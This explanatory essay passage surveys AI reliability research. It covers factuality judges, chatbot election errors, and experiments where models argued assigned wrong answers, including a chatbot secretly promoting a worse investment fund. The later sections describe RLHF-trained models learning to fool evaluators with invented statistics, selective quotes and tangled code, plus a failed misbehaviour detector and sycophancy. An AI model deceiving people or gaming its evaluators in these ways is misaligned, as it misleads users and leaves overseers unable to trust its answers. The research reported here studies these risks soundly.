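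Claim-level accuracy also doesn't account for what an answer leaves out. The FACTS image test therefore has people list the facts that a good answer to each question must include. A model judge then checks whether the answer covers them and whether it contains anything false, and the answer must pass both checks. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a model's description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it got the colour and position of the artist's signature wrong. Gemini 3 Pro passed the coverage check on 68% of questions and the check for false statements on 57%, while GPT-5 passed them on 60% and 65%. Checking only for false statements would have put GPT-5 eight points ahead, but Gemini 3 Pro passed both checks slightly more often, on 46% of questions against 44%.

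Some newer tests of professional work are stricter still. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, three model judges grade each document against a list of criteria. Even a document that meets all of them gets no credit if it contains a material claim that the source documents do not support.

False inferences are harder to catch. In "The mayor took office in 2019. Burglaries doubled in 2020", both claims may be true, but many readers will conclude that the mayor was to blame. The text doesn't state that conclusion, so a checker has no causal claim to rate.

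An answer can also emphasise the wrong thing. Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) describes Claude's summary of a California ballot measure on campaign finance. The summary contained plenty of useful information, but its conclusion was that the measure was about giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was about the influence of big money. Checking the summary's claims would not settle this disagreement, because what the measure is about is a matter of judgement.

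### How far model judges agree with people

Model judges almost always agree with people when comparing a short answer with a key. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two. However, when the grader marked 1,000 answers from a third person, it called 56 wrong, and 15 of those were right. About a quarter of its "incorrect" marks were therefore mistakes, though 15 errors in 1,000 answers make little difference to an overall score.

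Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each answer ten times, and they read the answers whose marks varied most. Approximate numbers caused some of the trouble. When asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, a model answered 8,333, and the original grader marked this wrong because the key gave 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. In general, it requires an exact match for small counts and allows about 1% either way for medium-sized numbers and 5% for very large ones.

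Judges do much worse on long answers. Cheng and colleagues compared their judge for the image test with people who had checked the answers sentence by sentence. The judge caught 78% of the contradictions that people had marked, and people agreed with only 63% of the contradictions it reported. Some of these disagreements may be the people's mistakes, but a two-point difference between models on such a test means very little.

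A judge may also favour its own work, and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) notes that earlier studies found models doing this. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge for the FACTS memory test, which ranks Google's models against those of other developers. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared its grades with those of a panel of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same.

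### Right answers with wrong reasons

The grader for SimpleQA Verified has instructions to ignore everything in a response except the direct answer, so a model that reaches the right date by a false argument gets full marks. This makes sense for a test of memory, but a person who wants to rely on the explanation needs a judge that also checks the reasoning.

Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models to answer a question correctly but give a false explanation and present it as sound, for instance that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding the two numbers gives five. In a separate prompt, they asked the same model whether the text combined a correct answer with wrong reasoning. When the chance-corrected scores are converted to plain percentages, the models recognised this 79% of the time on average. GPT-4o always recognised it, while GPT-5 did so only about 48% of the time, no better than chance.

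Incomplete reasoning was harder, with an average of 46%. But the line between complete and incomplete is not very clear. The instructions gave the example of a question asking which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, with the explanation that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig consider this incomplete, yet it rules out the other three options, which is arguably all the question requires. Some models may have scored badly because they wrote adequate explanations and then described them as adequate.

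Another reason for caution is that the expected reply was always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. Each model also judged only its own text, and might do better or worse with text it didn't write.

Consistent answers are not a sign that a model is reliable. In the study, models that answered more consistently also reproduced more of a set of medical errors that physicians had confirmed. The pattern did not hold from topic to topic within a single model, so it may reflect some other difference between the models.

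### Voting deadlines and polling places

Questions about how to vote have official answers, but these vary by state and can change between elections. Such questions would fail SimpleQA's rule that an answer must not change over time, and a model trained on last year's deadline can still give it with complete confidence.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on behalf of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The seven were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. NPR reports that 13.9% of the answers they gave in October on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, for example, Claude gave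 registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Error rates varied far more between chatbots than between questions. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven chatbots received the same questions, the other four must have averaged roughly 7%. A voter therefore can't infer much about the chatbot they use from the overall figure of 14%.

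Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface rather than its public product. The objection is reasonable, since a company can add election information to its website that developers' programs don't receive. But the nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through both routes and found similar results. If so, the missing safeguards cannot explain much of the one-in-three rate. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions and was still testing it, so October's figure may already be out of date.

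Chatbots' answers can also change without announcement. In 2024, ChatGPT gave a reporter the wrong deadline for postal ballots in North Carolina. Its answer was up to three days after election day, but ballots had to arrive by 7:30 p.m. on election day. CBS News reported in *ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to questions about how to vote in battleground states* that days later ChatGPT gave the right answer on a computer and one phone, but still gave the wrong one on another phone.

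AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections threaten to keep voters from polls* (2024) describes a workshop where election officials and AI researchers rated more than half of five models' answers inaccurate. Models have certainly improved since then, but it is unclear by how much, because later tests used different questions and raters. Such differences can produce very different results even within one year. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center, a policy institute, found at least one factual error in 32.5% of the chatbot answers it examined, while the seven-chatbot test found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers across all its questions, including those about candidates and policies. The latter figure rose to 10.9% when the test also counted misleading claims.

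David Rand of Cornell University suggested to Marketplace that voters ask several models the same question and look into any differences. Because the error rates varied so much, this would probably catch many of Claude's mistakes. It would not help if every chatbot had found the same outdated page. For a registration deadline, it is quicker to check the state's election website.

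## Quiz-takers talked into right and wrong answers

A voter who doubts the registration deadline a chatbot gives can look it up. Researchers have stopped people from looking up answers to test how well they can judge an answer based on little more than an adviser's arguments.

The basic experiment resembles Deception Chess, except that the experimenter has an answer key. A person answers a question, a persuader argues for an assigned answer that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the person then makes a final choice. The experimenter uses the key to count how often people are talked into right answers and how often into wrong ones.

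Persuader success is the share of attempts after which the quiz-taker picks the answer the persuader was assigned. The truth advantage is how much higher that share is when the assigned answer is true than when it is false. If persuaders succeed 80% of the time with true answers and 65% with false ones, the truth advantage is 15 percentage points. If the truth advantage is zero, an argument's success in convincing someone is no evidence that its conclusion is true.

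### Learning whether to trust an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report four such experiments, whose hypotheses and analysis plans they registered in advance. They wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question is which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (the answer is forwards). In a trial run, 90 students averaged 47% accuracy, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

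Each participant answered all 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for its assigned answer and allowed to lie. Participants knew only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

The adviser built a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. In every experiment except the third, it was right half the time in that conversation, whatever its record, so differences between groups on the last question show how much the record mattered.

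In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, advisers persuaded students 95% of the time if they had always been right before, 80% if they had been right half the time, and 61% if they had always been wrong. The table gives the advisers' success rates (%) on the last question in all four experiments.

| Experiment | Adviser | Correct answers shown? | Right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 times | Never right |
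|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25 | – | 6 |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19 | – | 16 |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4 | Another person | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

The 95% in Experiment 1 is reasonable, because an adviser who has just been right four times out of four deserves to be believed when you are unsure of the answer. The 61% is harder to excuse. When there are only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because you can do the opposite of what they suggest. Here, that meant students could keep their first answer. They had noticed the problem, and rated this adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

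The students were, however, very unsure of their own answers, because for the last question Jones and colleagues picked the one each student had been least confident about. Average confidence was 21%. They assumed that a student with confidence *c* would switch by chance (1 − *c*)/2 of the time, which is about 40% here. No group answered again without an adviser, so that figure is a guess. If it is roughly right, even the adviser with the worst possible record persuaded about 20 more students in every hundred to switch than would have switched by chance.

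Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The adviser's record made almost no difference to the success rates, which were 90%, 88% and 89%.

Students had taken part in the two earlier experiments at different times, so in Experiment 3 Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. To make persuasion harder, they chose a last question that the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the adviser who had always been right talked 67% of students out of their correct answer, while the one who had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

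The students without feedback often rejected the adviser's false claims. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But rejecting false claims did not make them trust the adviser less on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

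This caution was arguably sensible. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A student who marked an adviser down for every disagreement on these questions would have punished honest advisers nearly as often as dishonest ones. But the same caution means that people who use a chatbot mainly for questions they cannot check may never find out how reliable it is.

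### Hints and human advisers

Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and only saw one line that presented an answer as correct. These hints succeeded 17% of the time on the last question, compared with 42% for conversations, so most of the model's influence came from what it said in support of its answer.

Track records also mattered for hints when students saw the correct answers. Hints succeeded 25% of the time if earlier ones had always been right and 6% if they had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues expected a good record to help a conversational adviser more than it helped hints, because the adviser could build a relationship with the student, but they found no clear evidence of this on their main measure. Students may have treated the adviser as an instrument and simply learned how often it was right.

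In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions. The participants were American adults recruited online, and the 263 who made the decisions all saw the correct answers. Across all five conversations, GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%, including conversations where the two sides agreed from the start. When they disagreed in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time and the human advisers 50%.

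On the last question, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time when it had a perfect record and 55% when its record was mixed. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, possibly because they often did not understand the answers they were defending. When arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. One told their partner that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Somebody who hears a right answer defended like this may reasonably attribute the answer to luck. Experts might have gained more from a good record.

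Jones and colleagues also looked at whether people trust a model more after seeing it be right. They found little sign of this, mostly because trust was so high to begin with. Among people who had only seen GPT-5 be right, its success rate in disagreements rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, but the change was not statistically significant.

### Mistaken or lying?

At the end of each experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest errors, and that somebody had told it to mislead them. In Experiment 1, participants whose adviser had always been wrong rated honest error 5.7 out of 7 and deliberate misleading 5.9. Those with a half-reliable adviser rated both 4.9. The adviser, GPT-4.5, had in fact been told to argue for the wrong answers, and could usually have given the right ones if asked.

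It isn't obvious how the students could have told a mistake from a lie. A confident mistake about a helium balloon looks the same on the screen as a confident lie, and everyone had already been told in the consent form that the study involved some deception. The difference matters because someone who thinks an adviser is merely weak at physics may go on trusting it about money. An adviser that lies can also do far more damage than a weak one, as in the chess experiments with Gemini.

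### When the truth has an advantage

An adviser with a perfect record is also the one telling the truth, so a fair measure of the truth advantage has to separate it from the adviser's record. Jones and colleagues therefore pooled the first conversations from all four experiments with the last conversations from Experiments 1, 2 and 4, and kept only the 677 in which a model disagreed with the participant. The models persuaded participants 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 71% of the time when arguing for false ones.

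The truth advantage averaged ten points, but it varied widely with how confident people had been in their first answer. It was an estimated 1 point for people who had been 50% confident and 17 points for people who had been 90% confident. The advantage was larger at 90% confidence because the chance of talking people out of a right answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance of correcting a wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%.

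This is probably because confident people tend to know something they can test an argument against when they are right, but have only an intuition when they are wrong. Hints also showed no truth advantage in Experiment 3, even though students were confident, which suggests that people needed to hear the reasons to find fault with them.

The registered plan did not include the pooled analysis. A small part of the overall advantage comes from conversations in which the model conceded, which it did almost only when defending something false. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. Without the conversations in which the model conceded, the overall advantage falls just short of statistical significance, though the pattern with confidence becomes stronger.

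The registered test in Experiment 4 did find an advantage for true answers, on questions where people were about 90% confident. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The difference between the two gaps was well within chance, so it doesn't show that the truth matters less when a model is arguing. Human advisers did worst when they had to argue against a correct answer that they and their partner shared. They succeeded only 26% of the time, which may be because people are bad at defending what they believe to be false.

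In the first three experiments, students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly on their own, but were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Paid persuaders and questions about the near future

Jones and colleagues did not pay anyone for correct answers, so their participants may not have tried very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) let quiz-takers win £10 for accuracy and paid human persuaders for getting their assigned answers chosen.

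In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two options each. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Persuaders had to push either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

Claude talked quiz-takers into its answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the paid humans. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). Its messages were longer and contained more words such as "definitely" and "absolutely", which statistically explained part of its lead.

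About a third of the questions were forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher on a given day or whether it would rain in Phoenix. Nobody knew the answers to these during the quiz. Liu and colleagues told persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks and counted an argument as truthful if it agreed with that trend. They later scored quiz-takers' accuracy by what happened. The trend matched the outcome on 14 of the 18 forecasting questions, so on the other four the "deceptive" persuader was arguing for the answer that came true. Liu and colleagues also instructed Claude to treat whichever outcome it thought most likely as correct, which made the labels even less certain.

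Quiz-takers seem to have been easier to mislead about the future. Without the forecasting questions, Claude's success rate in persuading them of wrong answers drops from 45.7% to 40.0%, which implies a rate of about 57% on the forecasts. This makes sense, since nobody can know next week's share prices in the way they may know who painted *The Scream*.

Talking to Claude also raised people's average confidence to 78.9%, compared with 66.5% for people working alone. But their accuracy, combining the cases where Claude argued for right answers and for wrong ones, was about 69%, slightly below the 70% for people working alone. In Experiment 1 of Jones and colleagues, average confidence on the last question similarly rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

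### Why the two studies differ on the truth advantage

The two studies' results seem to differ greatly. Claude's success rates differ by 43 points between right and wrong answers, whereas the models in the pooled analysis by Jones and colleagues had a truth advantage of 10 points, and none when people were unsure.

Most of the advantage for right answers comes from how Liu and colleagues counted successes. They included questions where the quiz-taker would have picked the assigned answer anyway. People working alone got about 70% right, so a persuader who wrote nothing would have been credited with success about 70% of the time with right answers and 30% with wrong ones. This counting method therefore produces a truth advantage of 40 points without any persuasion.

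It is fairer to compare the persuaders by the share of answers they changed out of those they could have changed. People working alone got 29.8% of answers wrong. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose by 12.2 points, so on balance it corrected about 41% of these errors. When it argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 15.1 points, so it turned about 22% of the 70.2% that would have been right into errors. By this measure, the truth advantage is about 19 points, close to the 22 points that Jones and colleagues found in first conversations, where people were on average 90% confident.

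So the studies probably agree fairly well about people who have some idea of the answer, but they differ about people who have none. Liu and colleagues asked few questions where people had no idea of the answer. Some of their questions were almost impossible to get wrong, such as whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. On 12 questions, more than 90% of people working alone chose correctly. Excluding those questions raises Claude's success rate at persuading people of wrong answers to 50.2%. The payments and the warning that a partner might be unhelpful may also have made people more careful.

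The easy questions might also explain why people became warier of Claude during the quiz, since they could recognize an answer like Lassie Armstrong as wrong without being told. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question, mainly because people stopped falling for wrong answers. There was no such decline in Experiment 2 of Jones and colleagues.

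A follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones. If people working alone again got about 70% right, it corrected about 28% of errors and made 25% of correct answers wrong, so it was almost as persuasive when arguing for wrong answers as for right ones. It was better at misleading people than the human persuaders had been, but no better at helping them. This comparison is less reliable than the one with Claude because the human persuaders came from the first experiment, which used partly different questions.

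### Choosing between two index funds

Quiz questions are a little artificial because a wrong answer has no consequences. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested advice on an investment with small but real payouts. Participants received 100 units of play money in each of six rounds. They decided once how much to invest each round, then chose between two funds that tracked the same made-up index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3%.

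An investor who puts in *x* units each round ends up with an amount proportional to

(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

The index multiplies both funds equally, so the market doesn't affect which fund pays more. For somebody investing 100 units, A gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 and B gives 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, so B is better. For 45 units, A is better, giving 39.1 compared with 37.8 for B. The two are equal at 66.7 units. Financial advice rarely has such a clear right answer, because the better choice usually depends on how much risk a person wants to take.

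Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Other investors got advice from a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which was secretly instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. When it promoted the better fund, 87.2% chose correctly, and when it promoted the worse one, 34.4% did. The model could identify the better fund, since it picked the right one in 99% of trials when Greubel and colleagues asked it neutrally.

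The fall is bigger than the rise, but the quiz-takers also had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The table uses the same adjustment as for Claude. All figures are in per cent, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Study and adviser | Right with no adviser | Right when adviser pushed the right answer | Right when adviser pushed the wrong answer | Errors corrected | Correct choices spoiled |
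|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Claude | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 41 | 22 |
| Liu and colleagues, paid humans | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 26 | 11 |
| Greubel and colleagues, chatbot | 63.7 | 87.2 | 34.4 | 65 | 46 |
| Greubel and colleagues, paid humans | 63.7 | 80.1 | 48.8 | 45 | 23 |

In every row the truth has an advantage of 15 to 22 points, and the models moved people more than the humans did, toward both right and wrong answers. The human advisers in the fund experiment were ordinary participants who earned £2.50 if the investor chose their fund. People who said they worked as financial advisers were more persuasive. When they promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors chose correctly, but only 200 investors took part in that comparison.

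One group of investors was told about a conflict of interest but followed the chatbot as readily as everyone else. They knew that the chatbot came from their bank and that the participant playing the bank would earn a bonus if they chose a particular fund, but not which fund it was.

Being able to choose correctly without advice didn't protect investors either. Among those for whom Fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted Fund A. Many who chose B unaided may have done so just because its percentage fee was lower, since only 28.1% of investors for whom A was better chose correctly. If so, they didn't know why B was better for them and had little with which to counter a fluent argument for A.

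Investors' satisfaction would have been a poor measure of the advice's quality. They rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

### How far the results carry over

In all of these experiments, the model was told which side to argue for. The results show what a model can do for a company or a fraudster who wants people to choose a particular answer, but give little evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people. It is also unclear whether honest mistakes are as persuasive as deliberate falsehoods. A model that is free to choose its answer might express doubt when it is unsure, which would help the reader, or it might argue better for a wrong answer when it hasn't been told the answer is wrong.

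The finding that people cannot tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback comes from psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Experiment 4 used older adults, but all of its decision-makers saw the correct answers. The conversations were also few and short, lasting a little over a minute on average in Experiment 1. Somebody who uses the same chatbot for a year gets some feedback from experience, though it is slow and patchy. Questions about balloons also reveal little about political issues, where people hold firmer views and there is often no answer key.

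Participants also had no second adviser arguing for the other answer, and in both quiz studies they were forbidden to look anything up. A web search would have settled most of the trivia questions in seconds, so 46% is probably far too high an estimate of how often Claude could mislead a person who is willing to check.

But people do not always check when they can. In the fund experiment, the fees were on the screen and a few lines of arithmetic gave the answer. More than a third of investors still chose the worse fund without advice, and about two thirds did when the chatbot recommended it. They had little reason to be careful, because at average returns somebody who invested everything lost about six pence by choosing wrongly. Over 30 years of pension saving, a similar difference in fees could cost thousands of pounds, and people might take more care. Greubel and colleagues suggest that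 firms should not rely on this, and should automatically screen their chatbots' recommendations for products that are worse than an available alternative whatever the market does.

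## Models trained on human approval

In the quiz and fund experiments, models argued for wrong answers because researchers told them to. A model can also get better at making wrong answers convincing without anyone intending it. This may happen when a developer trains it on ratings from people who cannot always tell that an answer is wrong.

### Correctness, ratings and predicted ratings

Having a person rate every answer during RLHF would be too slow and expensive, so the developer collects ratings for a sample of answers and trains a second program, the reward model, to predict them. The language model then writes many new answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that the reward model scores highly.

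Correctness, human approval and the reward model's score are therefore different. The score estimates how a person, usually working quickly, would judge the answer. Training directly raises the score, and the developer hopes that approval and correctness will rise with it.

Sometimes a model's score rises but neither human approval nor correctness does. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, mention a summarising program from 2017 that scored highly on an automatic measure but wrote barely readable summaries. Anyone who reads such summaries can see the problem, but it is much harder to notice when approval rises with the score and correctness does not. Suppose raters are impressed by statistics and rarely check them. The reward model learns to give high scores to answers that contain statistics, and the language model learns to include them,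 whether real or invented. The next people to read its answers are impressed too, so the model seems to have improved.

### A test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether RLHF has this effect on people. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could count the mistakes that evaluators missed.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of each question's four options, the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a set of problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

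The researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on the reading task twice, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and once with a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. This imitated evaluators in a trial run, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing these two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts and 0.49 between people's verdicts and actual correctness.

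For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programming evaluators were ten students with Python experience. A practice round had already removed careless evaluators and people who simply agreed with the model from both groups. Reading evaluators had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in that time, so they had to skim or search. Programming evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

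Evaluators earned $3 for a right verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For a programming verdict, they earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether it was right and how sure they said they were. An evaluator who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong could expect to earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt, so the confidence ratings are not very informative, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

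The table shows what changed with training. Approval is in percentage points, and the other columns are in per cent.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
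| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. For that version, the published figures are enough to work out which answers gained approval. Approval counts the right and wrong answers that evaluators accept, while their error rate counts the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject. It follows that

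wrong answers accepted = (approval + error rate − correctness) / 2

where each term is a share of all answers. The change is (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points. Since approval rose by 9.4 points in total, nearly all of the increase consisted of wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, the error rate rose by much more than approval did, so evaluators must have rejected more right answers as well as accepting more wrong ones. They were wrong 58.5% of the time, and would have done better by tossing a coin.

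Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 for each row. This largely rules out the possibility that the false positive rate rose because training removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones, rather than because the model became more persuasive. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained than before.

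### How wrong answers became more convincing

Before training, many of the reading model's wrong answers were easy to spot. It might start by defending option A and end by defending option B, or invent evidence that had little to do with the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence fitted the answer. In a reply about open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". It also quoted the passage selectively, which is harder to catch because the quotations are real.

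The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the logic. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The evaluator easily found the error in the original model's program because the code was neatly divided into parts, but the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

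For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the models directly on correctness. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less, but approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. The reading model had learned to pick the right answer without learning to explain it, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer choosing between the models by approval would probably have released the less accurate one.

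They also tried a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the model that Wen and colleagues trained, it did little better than chance.

### Problems with the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the ICLR conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report finding faults in this work's code when they tried to build on it. When they reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, scores rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had published chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

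The likely cause was that the code cut each story off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. Llama 2's limits made some cutting necessary, but the model could have taken about eight times as much text. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. Because the language model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check the answer against the story, training could improve little except how plausible the argument sounded.

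Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

It is not clear how much each change contributed. When the researchers cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text clearly mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the score rose, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing information entirely explains the original pattern. The older model or its instructions probably contributed too, but the researchers did not have the computing budget to test this.

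More importantly, they did not repeat the human study. They showed that RLHF can make a model much more accurate when it can see the story, but a model that is right 72% of the time still gives many wrong answers. Training may also have made those answers more convincing, and only a test with people could show whether it did.

They also retrained a model in only one of the three settings. For programming, they inspected the code and found that it cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would be somewhat surprised, though, if this explained most of the effect in programming.

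### The reply, and what survives

The original paper's first author, Jiaxin Wen, and his co-authors replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because they wanted to see what a model learns from flawed supervision. They said they had neither told the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that real raters with little time cannot check a long article either. Wen also pointed out that judges in earlier debate experiments with QuALITY had not seen the whole story. However, those judges had help, including a tool that checked quotations.

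The reply is only partly convincing. A hurried rater who has the story can at least search it for a quotation, as this study's evaluators could, but a reward model without the story cannot. The paper also described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and did not mention the cuts. Readers therefore had good reason to treat the results as evidence about ordinary training, although the reading task results mostly are not.

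The measurements of the evaluators remain valid. They show that if a reward cannot track correctness, training on it can produce wrong answers that fool people, even when they have the story in front of them. They give little indication of how often this happens when models and raters have the information they need. The programming result is more reliable because most of the problem descriptions were complete. But the training used no human ratings, so the result is evidence about what happens when a developer rewards a model for passing two easy tests.

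*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some further support. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on one of the paper's benchmarks, including unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. So satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but the experiment did not measure how often people accepted a wrong answer as correct.

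### When raters prefer agreement

Raters can also favour a wrong answer because it agrees with what the user already thinks. Endorsing a user's false belief is a form of sycophancy, and researchers have often found that models do it more after training on human preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when to expect this increase.

They treat training as a reweighting of the answers a model would have given anyway. If the model originally gives an answer *y* with probability π(*y*), and the answer's reward is *r*(*y*), the probability after training is proportional to

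π(*y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*))

where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share *p* of the model's possible answers agree with it while the rest correct it. After training, the share that agrees is

*pA* / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*)

where *A* is the average of e^(β*r*) over agreeing answers and *C* is its average over correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common exactly when *A* is larger than *C*. If training is gentle, this comes down to whether agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

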